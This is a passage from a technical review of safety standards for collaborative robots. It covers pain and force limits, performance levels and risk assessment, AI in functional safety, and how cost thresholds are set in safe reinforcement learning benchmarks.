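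The Magdeburg team raised the same question more carefully. Earlier experiments on people suggest that bruising or swelling from a blunt contact begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. If so, a limit could permit brief pain and still prevent injury. The figure is tentative because, at the time, only one pilot study had looked for the onset of injury in more than one person.

If the factor of three is accurate, the standard's force limits look better than they do when compared with pain thresholds. Three times the Magdeburg impact limit is 270 N at the abdomen and 600 N at the thigh, while the standard allows 220 N and 440 N. Blows at the standard's limits would hurt most people but probably not bruise them, which fits the force limits' original purpose of preventing injury. The shoulder is an exception, since the standard allows 420 N there and three times the Magdeburg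 limit is 300 N. The factor is less informative for small, hard contacts, because repeated presses with the Mainz plunger sometimes left bruises at pressures below the present limits.

### Stiffness and its effect on speed

Converting a force limit into a speed limit for a robot requires knowing the stiffness of the tissue it might hit. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that nobody had verified the standard's stiffness values by experiment. They calculated new values from the Magdeburg pendulum tests by plotting force against how far the tissue compressed.

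The curves typically start flat and then rise in a nearly straight line, so two straight lines describe them better than one. The steeper line, which covers most of the force, has a slope of 1.7 N/mm at the abdomen and 233 N/mm at the forehead. The standard gives thighs and knees a single value of 50 N/mm, but the measured values are 12 N/mm for the thigh muscle and 72 N/mm for the kneecap.

These values also have weaknesses. The foam pad deformed along with the body, so Behrens and Zimmermann had to use the curves from the small metal plunger and scale them up to the force limits for blunt contact. They justified this by citing another study's finding that pain sets in at about the same depth whatever the size of the object. Some body parts also shifted despite the straps, which makes the tissue look softer than it is.

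The 2024 Korean trial gives some independent support for the lower thigh stiffness. The pendulum's force on the thigh peaked after 35 ms on average with the cylinder and 41 ms with the wedge. With the standard's stiffness and body mass, the peak should come after about 23 ms. Softer tissue takes longer to compress, so with the new value the peak should come after about 47 ms.

New limits and new stiffness values can change a robot's permitted speed in opposite directions. The table below applies the standard's speed formula to a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hitting a body part that is free to recoil.

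| Place | Standard: force, stiffness | Speed | Magdeburg: force, stiffness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 280 N, 25 N/mm | 0.63 m/s | 110 N, 26 N/mm | 0.24 m/s |
| Back of the hand | 280 N, 75 N/mm | 1.36 m/s | 250 N, 48 N/mm | 1.52 m/s |
| Thigh muscle | 440 N, 50 N/mm | 0.66 m/s | 220 N, 12 N/mm | 0.67 m/s |
| Kneecap | 440 N, 50 N/mm | 0.66 m/s | 310 N, 72 N/mm | 0.39 m/s |

*The Magdeburg forces are those that Behrens and Zimmermann used, from the 2019 report. They differ slightly from the later fitted limits.*

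At the thigh, the force limit halves but the permitted speed hardly changes, because the old force limit and the old stiffness were both too high and the errors cancelled. At the breastbone, the old stiffness was about right, so the lower force limit cuts the permitted speed by more than half. Comparing only the force limits would wrongly suggest that the old permitted speed at the thigh was far too high.

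Changing only one of the two numbers would therefore be a mistake. Using the new force limit with the old stiffness would restrict the robot to 0.33 m/s at the thigh, half the speed the new data allow, and would permit 0.47 m/s at the kneecap, which is too fast. A similar problem affects the instruments that inspectors use to measure the force of a robot's impact, because an instrument with the wrong spring gives the wrong force. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that using the new limits with the old springs could put workers' health at serious risk.

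The instruments they propose have the same problem. They recommend a set of five springs, each of which needs a firm rubbery layer on top to keep the pressure film from creasing. When they pressed the stiffest combination of spring and layer with the small plunger, its stiffness was only 74 N/mm, about half that of the shin and a third that of the forehead. For contacts of that size, the instrument would read too low for bony parts of the body.

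### What the 2025 edition kept

None of these numbers is in the current standard. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted the 2016 contact limits unchanged, including the doubling for impacts, in Annex M of Part 2. By then the pain thresholds had been available for five years and the stiffness values for more than three.

Neither Zanella and colleagues nor Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains why the limits stayed the same. Nelson Shea, who led the revision, says its biggest conceptual change was to state requirements that the 2011 edition had only implied. The expert group had 160 members, mostly from industry.

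The committee may have reprinted the old table because that was the easiest way to reach consensus. New force limits would also have required new stiffness values and, with them, new springs in measuring instruments. For pressure, the committee would have had to choose between a study of 100 people whose peaks look too high and a control group of 11. This explanation is a guess, but it also fits what is planned next.

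Nelson Shea writes that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually "become its own standard", and Zanella and colleagues expect the revised document to keep its number. Work on the revision has begun. Because the limits are in a separate document, a committee can correct a pressure or stiffness value without reopening the whole robot standard. Manufacturers have to adapt to the new edition of the robot standard by the time ISO withdraws the old one, probably in spring 2027, and they are still using the 2016 limits.

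Waiting puts workers at risk, because a robot that meets the standard may strike someone's breastbone at more than twice the speed the Magdeburg results support. It also slows companies down, since the measured limits would let robots move faster around hands, the part of the body most likely to be near the work. Because Annex M is guidance, a careful company can already use stricter values, but it gets no credit for doing so when a competitor's faster robot also complies.

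There is also a reason to keep the present table stable. Companies have measured and approved their installations against it, and each change means new measurements, sometimes with new instruments. If ISO had adopted the control group's pressures in 2020 and a larger study had then overturned them, companies would have had to repeat their measurements twice. This is a good argument for waiting to change the pressure limits, but a weaker one for the force limits, where results from about 40 people at most measurement points would replace estimates that ISO itself called provisional.

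A direct comparison of the raw sensor readings from both laboratories would help most to explain the gap between their pressure results. The Magdeburg team has not published its full dataset, which legally belongs to the study's contractor. Its reports give the spread of results at every point and the parameters of the fitted curves. An outsider can use these to work out a limit for a different percentile or a different share of women, but cannot run the Mainz and Magdeburg pressure images through the same software to see whether the gap disappears. The insurers are well placed to arrange this, since they funded both studies and their research institute has already passed the Mainz results to Magdeburg.

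## How reliable a protective function must be

A force limit or a separation distance protects a worker only while the equipment that enforces it works. If a floor scanner fails to detect someone, the robot keeps moving at full speed. The standards therefore also limit how often such equipment may fail. They use the term "safety function" for a protective function, such as stopping the robot when someone enters a zone. A safety function covers every part that has to work, from the sensor to the controller and the brakes.

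### Performance levels and the risk graph

ISO 13849-1, the general standard on safety-related controls for machinery, grades protective functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, so a scanner fault that stops the robot for no reason does not count as dangerous.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years of continuous running per failure |
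|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 |

A function at the weak end of level d has a 1 in 500 chance of failing dangerously in a working year of 2,000 hours.

To find the level a function needs, an assessor can use the standard's risk graph, which asks what could happen without the function. Each of its three questions has two possible answers:

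- **Severity.** S1 is a slight injury that normally heals, and S2 is an irreversible injury or death.
- **Exposure.** F1 means people are seldom or briefly in danger, and F2 means they are often or continuously in danger. Without a reason to decide otherwise, the standard draws the line at once every 15 minutes.
- **Avoidance.** P1 means a person could avoid the harm under specific conditions, and P2 means they hardly could.

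| | F1, P1 | F2, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

In effect, the assessor starts at level a, then goes up two levels for a severe injury, one for frequent exposure, and one for harm that is hard to avoid.

### A daily inspection in a robot cell

*From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) describes a fenced cell in which a robot works on parts that arrive on pallets. Once a day an operator goes in to look at a part the robot holds up in its gripper. The hazard is the moving arm, which could hit the operator or make them step back and fall. The protective function is a scanner linked to safety software that slows the robot as the operator approaches and then holds it still.

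Without that function, an arm built for factory work could crush someone, so the severity is S2. One short visit a day is F1. An operator standing at the gripper has little chance of dodging a sudden movement, which is P2. On the graph, these ratings lead to level d. Two risk assessment specialists, whose answer Malm and colleagues used as a reference, also chose level d. The scanner, controller and brakes together must therefore fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

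Assessors could disagree about each of these answers. One who thinks a trained operator could step clear arrives at level c, and one who counts a daily visit as frequent arrives at level e. One who expects only bruises arrives at level b, or at level a if they also think the operator could step clear.

### Whether assessors agree

Malm and colleagues gave this hazard and eight others from the same cell to 17 assessors. For the daily inspection, one chose level a, three chose b, three chose c, five chose d and five chose e. Two assessors picked at random would have agreed less than one time in five. The maximum failure rate for level a is a thousand times that for level e.

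Seven of the nine hazards needed a protective function. For those seven, the assessors matched the reference answer in 32 of 117 ratings, or 27 per cent. Picking one of the five levels at random would have matched 20 per cent of the time. The assessors were within one level of the reference in 82 ratings. They were too strict in 57 ratings and too lenient in 28.

The reference answers are also judgements, and they are not always convincing. One hazard was that someone might close the door and restart the cell while a technician was out of sight under a conveyor. The specialists chose level a because written instructions tell technicians to padlock the door open. None of the 17 assessors chose level a, and nine chose level c. The assessors had apparently missed the instruction, but it is a weak reason for a low requirement because a tired technician can forget to follow it.

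The test probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Assessors spent little time on each case and usually had no standards or data, whereas in most companies safety staff and designers assess risks together. Assessors also matched the reference answers more often when the descriptions were easier to read (a correlation of 0.69). In a parallel test on loaders, bulldozers and lifting platforms, the correlation was 0.90. The reference answers in that test came from published standards, and the 19 assessors, some of them small groups, still matched them only about a quarter of the time.

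All the assessors also rated their cases with the method in IEC 62061, a second standard for machine controls. The method has four questions, each with three to five possible answers. The two methods gave equivalent requirements in 152 of 299 pairs of ratings, so the choice of standard changed the result about half the time, even when the same person rated the same hazard. IRSST's *Machine Safety*, a summary of research at a Quebec institute for workplace safety, reports that the structure of a risk estimation tool can strongly influence its result. In *Risk estimation studies in the context of a machine control function* (Hietikko, Malm and Alanen, 2011), several groups rated the same protective function and also reached different results.

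Robots that share space with people depend heavily on these ratings. *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, 2020) is a review of ISO/TS 15066 in *Safety Science*. It treats close interaction with an operator as an important safety concern and links safety assurance to the results of hazard analysis. This order is sensible, but an error in the rating then carries over into every safeguard designed from it.

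### Data and convention in the graph

An assessor can measure how often people enter a cell, and injury records can help with severity. The rest of the graph is convention. It has no input for accident statistics, and other industries turn similar answers into different requirements. The graph for earth-moving machinery closely resembles the one in ISO 13849-1 but gives results one level lower. Under the standard for farm machinery, even a possibly fatal hazard needs only ordinary quality management if exposure is rare and at least 99 in 100 people could control the situation. The ISO 13849-1 graph gives at least level c for any severe injury.

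The steps between levels are also uneven, in a way that exposure doesn't explain. Changing the exposure answer from F1 to F2 cuts the highest permitted failure rate tenfold when it raises the required level from a to b or from d to e, but only about threefold when it raises the level from b to c or from c to d.

Infrequent exposure is also a doubtful reason to accept a less reliable scanner. If the scanner in the robot cell fails and nothing tests it, the next operator who walks in has no protection. Ten visits a day instead of one would only make this happen sooner.

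The graph is based on the assumption that the hazardous event is certain to happen, as the trade journal *PAPERmaking!* (2017) notes. Under the 2016 version of the standard, assessors may go down one level if the event is unlikely, but Wieland's *Safety Guidelines Poster* (2018) omits this option because the standard gives no method for justifying it.

ISO's guidance on risk assessment, quoted by Malm and colleagues, says that risk assessments are "not scientific exercises" and that effort is better spent on reducing risk than on perfecting the ratings. This is a fair defence of a quick and rather strict tool, but Malm and colleagues reply that a wrong rating can still lead to a dangerous or expensive machine. They surveyed people who work on machine safety, mostly in Finland. On average, respondents estimated that raising a control system from level c to level d adds about 80 per cent to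 its development cost, though their answers varied widely. So a designer whose assessment gives level d has a strong incentive to reconsider the avoidance question.

### Showing that a function meets its level

Engineers calculate the failure rate because they cannot observe one scanner for 114 years. They start with each component's mean time to dangerous failure, which in the survey came most often from manufacturers' data sheets.

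Suppose a scanner, a controller and a brake each have a mean time to dangerous failure of 150 years. All three must work, so their failure rates add up and the chain has a mean time of 50 years, or 2.3 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level c. Better components help only up to 100 years, the most that ISO 13849-1 credits to a single chain. That limit corresponds to 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, just short of level d.

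Redundancy gets past this barrier because, with a second, independent chain of the same quality, the robot still stops if either chain works. After 20 years each chain has a 33 per cent chance of having failed, so the chance that both have failed is 11 per cent. Averaged over the 20 years, that is about 0.6 failures per million hours, which is level d.

Diagnostics reduce the rate further. If the controller tests both chains every day, detects every fault and stops the robot whenever it finds one, the operator is left unprotected only when both chains fail on the same day. This happens at a rate of about one in eight billion per hour.

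Both chains are then most likely to fail together from a shared cause, such as a voltage surge or overheating. If only 2 per cent of a chain's failures have a shared cause, they disable both chains about once per 22 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independent failures coincide. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires a design to score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of precautions. The checklist is a reasonable way to make designers think about shared causes, but its points are another convention inside a calculation that looks purely statistical.

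A failure rate calculated from component data also leaves out design mistakes, so a protective function can fail to protect people more often than the rate suggests. A scanner mounted too high misses a crawling person every time, even if none of its parts ever breaks. Malm and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which 40 per cent of the faults that contributed to incidents with programmable safety systems arose while people were specifying the safety requirements.

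### What ISO 10218 required in 2011 and requires now

A standard for a particular kind of machine can set the level, so that manufacturers don't need to use the risk graph. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) compares the two editions of ISO 10218-1. The 2011 edition required level d with a "category 3" design, in which no single fault may disable the protective function. In practice this usually means two channels. The same requirement applied to a small desktop arm and a machine that lifts cars.

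The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. A robot belongs to Class I only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Its moving parts have a mass of at most 10 kg. If the base moves as well, its mass counts too.
- Its tool can reach a speed of at most 250 mm/s.
- It can exert a force of at most 50 N.

These limits apply to what the arm is physically able to do, so a stronger robot does not qualify even if its software keeps it within them. Taczała, a product manager for industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the same three limits. All other robots are in Class II, which should include the vast majority, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

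| | Required reliability of the robot's protective functions |
|---|---|
| 2011, all robots | Level d, category 3 |
| 2025, Class II | Level d, with either category 3 or fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours |
| 2025, Class I | Level b |

The alternative for Class II allows a single channel with regular automatic tests, as long as its calculated failure rate is less than half the maximum for level d. Ferraro and colleagues do not explain where the 4.43 comes from. Its three significant figures suggest that it was calculated, but failure data and a points checklist can hardly support that precision.

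For Class I, a single channel without monitoring can be enough. This lower level rests on the argument that a Class I robot cannot do much harm even when its protection fails, so the class boundaries need as much scrutiny as a contact limit. The speed boundary is the old cap for manual mode, which never had a documented derivation.

The force boundary has a clearer basis. An annex of the standard specifies a test that measures how hard the robot can press downwards and sideways. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N on a contact area of 0.5 cm² gives a pressure of 100 N/cm², and note that both the force and the pressure are below the limits from the Mainz pain study for every part of the body. (They also found a contact area of 1 cm² elsewhere in the final draft and asked for clarification.) The lowest pressure limit is 110 N/cm², at the jaw muscle, but half the volunteers felt pain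 there at 66 N/cm² or less. A Class I robot can therefore hurt people, though it is unlikely to injure them seriously unless it carries something sharp or hot.

The test could also miss the start of a collision. Ferraro and colleagues treat the measured force as that of a sustained pinch. According to the speed formula in ISO/TS 15066, a robot with 10 kg of moving parts and no payload exerts a peak force of about 153 N when it hits a trapped hand at 250 mm/s. This is about three times the class boundary and slightly above the 140 N pinch limit for a hand.

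The class describes the arm without its tool, so a light arm that holds a welding torch is still Class I. The integrator must determine the level that the whole application needs. If one stop function relies on a robot at level b and a gripper at level c, and the exact failure rates are unknown, the combination gets no more than level b. The integrator can add an independent protective device outside the robot, but cannot make an untested single channel inside it reach level d. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that integrators should estimate this work before choosing a Class I robot for a high-risk job. The lower requirement makes the robot cheaper to build and can move some of the cost to the integrator.

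### Learned components

These calculations assume hardware that fails at a known average rate. A neural network that detects people in camera images does not wear out. If it misses a crouching worker, it will probably do so in every similar image, and so will a second copy of the same network. Its mistakes are repeatable, like those of the badly mounted scanner, but nobody wrote the rule that causes them, so an inspector has no specification to check the network against.

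ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem in 2024, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the protective function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component |
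|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Part of the protective system, with (A1) or without (A2) the ability to make its decisions automatically |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the protective system, with the same distinction |
| C | Outside the protective function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the protective function and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The report also classifies AI components by whether engineers can verify them. Existing standards are enough for some components, others need extra methods, and for the rest the report identifies no adequate methods. It places deep learning models in one of the last two groups. The classification does not matter at level D, because the conventional protective function does not depend on the AI.

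In a robot cell, a network that decides when to stop the arm would be at level A1. If a conventional scanner makes that decision and the network only plans the robot's path, a designer can aim for level D.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. Its model forecasts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early. A separate conventional system shuts off the flow when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the model predicts. Flehmig and colleagues classify the model as level D.

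That classification is open to question, because the forecast is meant to let operators act before the shutdown is necessary, and the technical report's own example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the model belongs at level C, the designer would have to show that the model itself is verifiable. The separation does protect people from a bad forecast, as long as operators do not come to rely on the model and respond more slowly to the gas sensors.

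ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that will contain requirements, is in preparation. Its first part will cover AI inside protective functions, conventional protection around AI systems, and AI as a development tool, according to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft and wrote that no standard on the subject existed.

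## Costs and thresholds in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

An engineer who can't verify a neural network can keep it outside the protective function and let a conventional scanner stop the robot. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning instead try to train agents that avoid danger by themselves. They compare training methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with both a reward and a cost. The best-known benchmarks for simulated robots use a cost threshold of 25, which usually means 25 unsafe steps per run. OpenAI introduced that number in its 2019 Safety Gym experiments and gave no reason for it in the paper.

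### Five obstacles and a cost of 1

Safety Gym places a simulated robot in a cluttered area and rewards it for reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box. The robot is a point that can turn and drive, a small car, or a four-legged walker named Doggo. The layout changes at random before every run, so an agent can't memorise a safe path.

Ray and colleagues justify the design by appealing to engineering practice. They argue that making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and they cite a reliability textbook, a primer on system safety and NASA's general safety requirements. This supports keeping the constraint separate from the reward, but they take no numbers from these works.

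There are five kinds of obstacle:

- **Hazards** are circles on the ground that the robot must not enter.
- **Vases** are small, fragile blocks that it must not touch or move.
- **Pillars** are fixed and rigid, and it must not touch them.
- **Buttons** are a danger only in the button task, where it must not press the wrong one.
- **Gremlins** move around quickly, and it must keep out of their way.

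The experiments use the default cost of 1 for each unsafe step, no matter how many unsafe things happen in it. A step in which the robot hits a gremlin while inside a painted circle therefore has the same cost as a step in which it only enters the circle. None of the obstacles represents a person. Ray and colleagues say the obstacles are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but don't simulate those problems exactly.

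The costs also set the difficulty. At level 1 of the goal task, the area contains a vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. At level 2, hitting a vase incurs a cost of 1, although the vases are no more fragile than at level 1.

Each run lasts 1,000 steps, so a threshold of 25 allows an average of 2.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe. The number may have been chosen to distinguish agents that ignore cost from agents that limit it. In later experiments on 40 similar navigation tasks, the lowest average cost for agents that ignored it was about 33, just above the threshold. This would be a sensible reason to choose a threshold for a test, but it has nothing to do with injury.

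### The first results

Ray and colleagues' baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that maximises reward and ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for cost and adjusts its size during training. The designer sets a threshold for the average cost, here 25, and the penalty grows while the average is above it and shrinks while it is below. At each update, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) looks for the policy change that should raise reward the most while keeping the predicted cost within the threshold, without using a running penalty.

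| Algorithm | Reward | Cost in excess of 25 | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

*Averages over 18 tasks, as multiples of PPO's result.*

On a task where PPO's average cost was 100, an excess of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 69, and an excess of 0.026 would mean about 27. PPO-Lagrangian thus came close to the threshold but earned only a quarter of PPO's reward. CPO kept most of the reward and missed the threshold by a wide margin, which contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced it. (Achiam wrote that paper with others and is also an author of Safety Gym.)

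PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the threshold with Doggo but earned no reward. An agent can score well on safety because it has barely learned to walk.

### What 25 unsafe steps permit

The simulated steps are short. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark, uses a step of 8 milliseconds for its version of the point robot. At that rate, 1,000 steps take 8 seconds and 25 unsafe steps take 0.2 seconds.

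Suppose the gremlins were people and each step of contact cost 1. All three of these robots would have an average cost of exactly 25:

| Behaviour | Average cost per run | Average over the worst 5 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One contact of 0.2 seconds in every run | 25 | 25 |
| 25 separate blows of one step each in every run | 25 | 25 |
| Pressing on someone for all 8 seconds in one run out of 40, and no contact in the others | 25 | 500 |

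The first robot touches someone 450 times an hour, while the third does so only about 11 times an hour, but each contact may crush the person. The single total doesn't show this difference because a frequent small cost and a rare large one can have the same average.

Ray and colleagues mention a constraint on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs. In the example, limiting this average to 25 for the worst 5 per cent of runs would rule out the third robot and allow the other two.

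If a brush and a blow both cost 1 per step, a limit on the total cost cannot distinguish them. The designer would have to give them different costs, for example 1 for a brush and 1,000 for a crushed hand. A threshold of 25 would then allow one crushed hand per 40 runs, or about one every five minutes. That threshold would be absurd, even though the costs would be more realistic. Ray and colleagues write that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk, which is true only if the costs reflect severity.

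The threshold of 25 can be defended on the grounds that nobody proposed it as a limit for a real robot. Safety Gym supplies the costs and leaves the threshold to the system's human designer. Its purpose is to compare algorithms, so it matters more that everyone uses the same threshold than that the threshold is right. A method that can hold the average cost at 25 may also be able to hold it at a limit derived from injuries.

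This is a good defence of using an arbitrary number in a test, but a weaker defence of describing agents that pass as "safe", which many papers do. It also relies on the number having little effect on which algorithm looks best, and the results from CRAX cast doubt on that.

### Speed limits taken from the agents

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, more tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. It kept the threshold of 25 and listed it among each algorithm's settings, next to the learning rate and batch size.

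Safety-Gymnasium also includes speed limits. A simulated body earns reward for running forward, and each step above the limit incurs a cost of 1. According to the project's documentation page *Safe Velocity*, the limit is 50 per cent of the highest speed an agent reached after training with PPO for a million steps, though another version of the page says ten million.

| Simulated body | Earlier limit | Current limit, also CRAX level 1 | CRAX level 3 |
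|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 1.31 |
| Half-cheetah | 2.88 | 3.21 | 1.60 |
| Walker | 1.71 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| Humanoid | 2.35 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

*Speed limits in m/s.*

The hopper's limit doubled between the two versions, and the humanoid's fell by 40 per cent. The documentation doesn't explain the changes. The limit depends on how fast a trained agent ran, so a better training run is enough to raise it, even though a faster body is generally more dangerous in a collision. The 250 mm/s cap on industrial robots stays the same however fast the robot can move.

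A relative limit makes the task about equally demanding for fast and slow bodies, which is useful in a benchmark. Ji and colleagues set a similar limit for a simulated hand. A finger joint that can turn 20 degrees either way may turn only 10, and the cost is 1 whenever it goes further. Half the range is a clear rule for an algorithm to learn, but exceeding it damages nothing in the simulation.

At level 1, CRAX uses Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits, rounded to two decimals, but the two projects describe them differently. Tomilin and colleagues give CRAX's limits at levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times the speed of an unconstrained agent. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives the level 1 numbers as half the speed of an unconstrained agent. These descriptions can both be right only if Safety-Gymnasium's unconstrained agents ran about twice as fast as CRAX's.

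The published results fit Safety-Gymnasium's description of the limit better. In Ji and colleagues' tests, PPO exceeded the ant's limit on about 944 of 1,000 steps, which is unlikely if the limit was the agent's own top speed. PPO-Lagrangian almost always stayed below the limit and earned 55 per cent of PPO's reward. If the limit is half an unconstrained agent's speed, CRAX's level 3 allows only about a quarter of that speed.

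Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation results may not transfer to complex safety-critical applications, and that they have not fully covered constraints related to people. Their tests also show that a safety result can depend on how an algorithm is implemented. On the easier goal task with the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 1.5 times the threshold in their implementation and 0.77 times the same threshold in OpenAI's, so only OpenAI's version passed.

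### The same 25 in CRAX

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Its default threshold is 25 for all of them, although the runs differ in length. If each unsafe step costs 1, the threshold allows very different amounts of unsafe behaviour:

| Task | Steps per run | Length of run | Unsafe share allowed | Unsafe time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching for a target | 200 | 4 s | 12.5% | 0.5 s |
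| Six-legged robot walking with some feet raised | 500 | 25 s | 5% | 1.25 s |
| Point robot driving to goals | 1,000 | 8 s | 2.5% | 0.2 s |
| Humanoid running below a speed limit | 2,000 | 30 s | 1.25% | 0.38 s |

The thresholds allow the arm to be unsafe ten times as often as the humanoid, relative to the length of the run. Nothing about the tasks suggests that an arm in a forbidden zone is a tenth as serious as a humanoid running too fast.

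Several tasks use graded costs instead of a flat 1. For a humanoid that has to stay below a low ceiling, the cost rises with its height above the limit. For a walker that has to avoid zones on its path, the cost rises with the square of how far its foot goes in, so grazing the edge adds much less cost than landing in the middle. Grading is an improvement because worse violations receive higher costs. But each task has its own scale, set by hand, so a total of 25 in one task has no clear relation to a total of 25 in another.

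The threshold is also ambiguous, because the formulas and the experiments add up costs differently. Ji and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues both state the constraint for discounted costs, which count for less the later they occur. With the usual discount of 1 per cent per step, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to no more than 100, so a threshold of 25 would allow the agent to be unsafe about a quarter of the time. In their experiments, both teams compare 25 with the undiscounted total, which is about ten times stricter for a run of 1,000 steps.

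On two of the level 1 tasks, agents meet the cost threshold even when trained with PPO, which ignores cost. Their average cost at the end of training was 20.2 on the ceiling task and 15.0 on the path task. The threshold on these tasks therefore can't show whether a method teaches agents to limit cost. Tomilin and colleagues point out that differences between methods there come only from reward.

The paper compares seven methods that account for cost, with PPO as a reference, and trains each ten times on every task and level. A method wins if it earns the highest reward among those whose average cost is below 25.

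| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Takes small policy steps that bound the expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty up and down | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a penalty with a steadier controller | 1 | 79% |
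| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent how much of its allowance is left | 1 | 25% |

No method was best in every case, but P3O and FOCOPS were best most often. PPO-Lagrangian stayed below the cost threshold most reliably, but its reward was often low.

PPOCost's results support Ray and colleagues' argument against fixed penalties. At level 1, with the same penalty, its average cost was 1.0 on the humanoid speed task and about 151 on the task where the point robot had to push a block. A designer could hardly have predicted either figure from the size of the penalty.

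The ranking depends on exactly where the threshold is. On the easiest goal task, FOCOPS earned the highest reward of the safety methods, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 counted as unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian therefore won, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. A threshold of 25.2 would have made FOCOPS the winner. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the threshold in only one of 24 cases, with an average cost of 25.3. Both differences in cost are too small to count as differences in safety.

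Meeting the cost threshold also means little when an algorithm earns almost no reward. At the hardest level of the six-legged task, PPO-Lagrangian counted as safe with a reward of 0.0, and P3O had the highest reward of the algorithms that counted as safe, at 0.1. PPO earned 15.6 by stepping in prohibited places.

There are other reasons to read the table loosely. Lowering one general PPO setting roughly tripled the rewards of P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on the block-pushing task, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that with three training runs per method, the typical margin of error on a final score was about 40 per cent of the score. The 2019 Safety Gym results also came from three runs per task, although averaging over 18 tasks makes the totals steadier.

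The threshold applies to the finished agent, but agents can also do damage while they learn. P3O usually overshot the threshold the most during training. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess was larger than the threshold of 25 itself. This is harmless in a simulator, but Safety Gym was created out of concern about training on real robots.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with thresholds of 15 and 35. It adapted to both, but tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. A designer could use a curve like this to see how much performance is lost at each level of safety, but not to decide which level is acceptable, because it measures safety in steps rather than injuries.

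### A threshold of zero

One response is to require no unsafe steps at all instead of choosing a threshold. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive threshold turns part of the problem into a parameter to tune. They accept positive thresholds for costs such as wear or battery use. For collisions with people, they want the probability of any violation to be zero. Since costs are never negative, this is the same as requiring an expected cost of zero.

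Existing methods do badly with this target. Under PPO-Lagrangian, the penalty can only grow, because the cost can never fall below the threshold. If a room contains both a reward and a dangerous machine, the quickest way to reduce the cost is to stay out of the room, so an agent trained with CPO may never learn to go in for the reward while avoiding the machine.

Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost, 75 per cent in their main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They prove that, for problems with a finite number of states and actions, an idealised version reaches zero cost wherever possible and achieves the highest reward available at that cost.

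The average cost did not reach zero on the harder tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium's harder goal task with the point robot, 68 per cent of runs had no violation and the average cost was 18, so the runs with violations averaged about 56 unsafe steps. This agent would pass as safe at a threshold of 25, although it broke the rule in about a third of its runs. The share of runs without a violation is much easier to interpret than an average cost, and benchmarks could report it whatever threshold they use.

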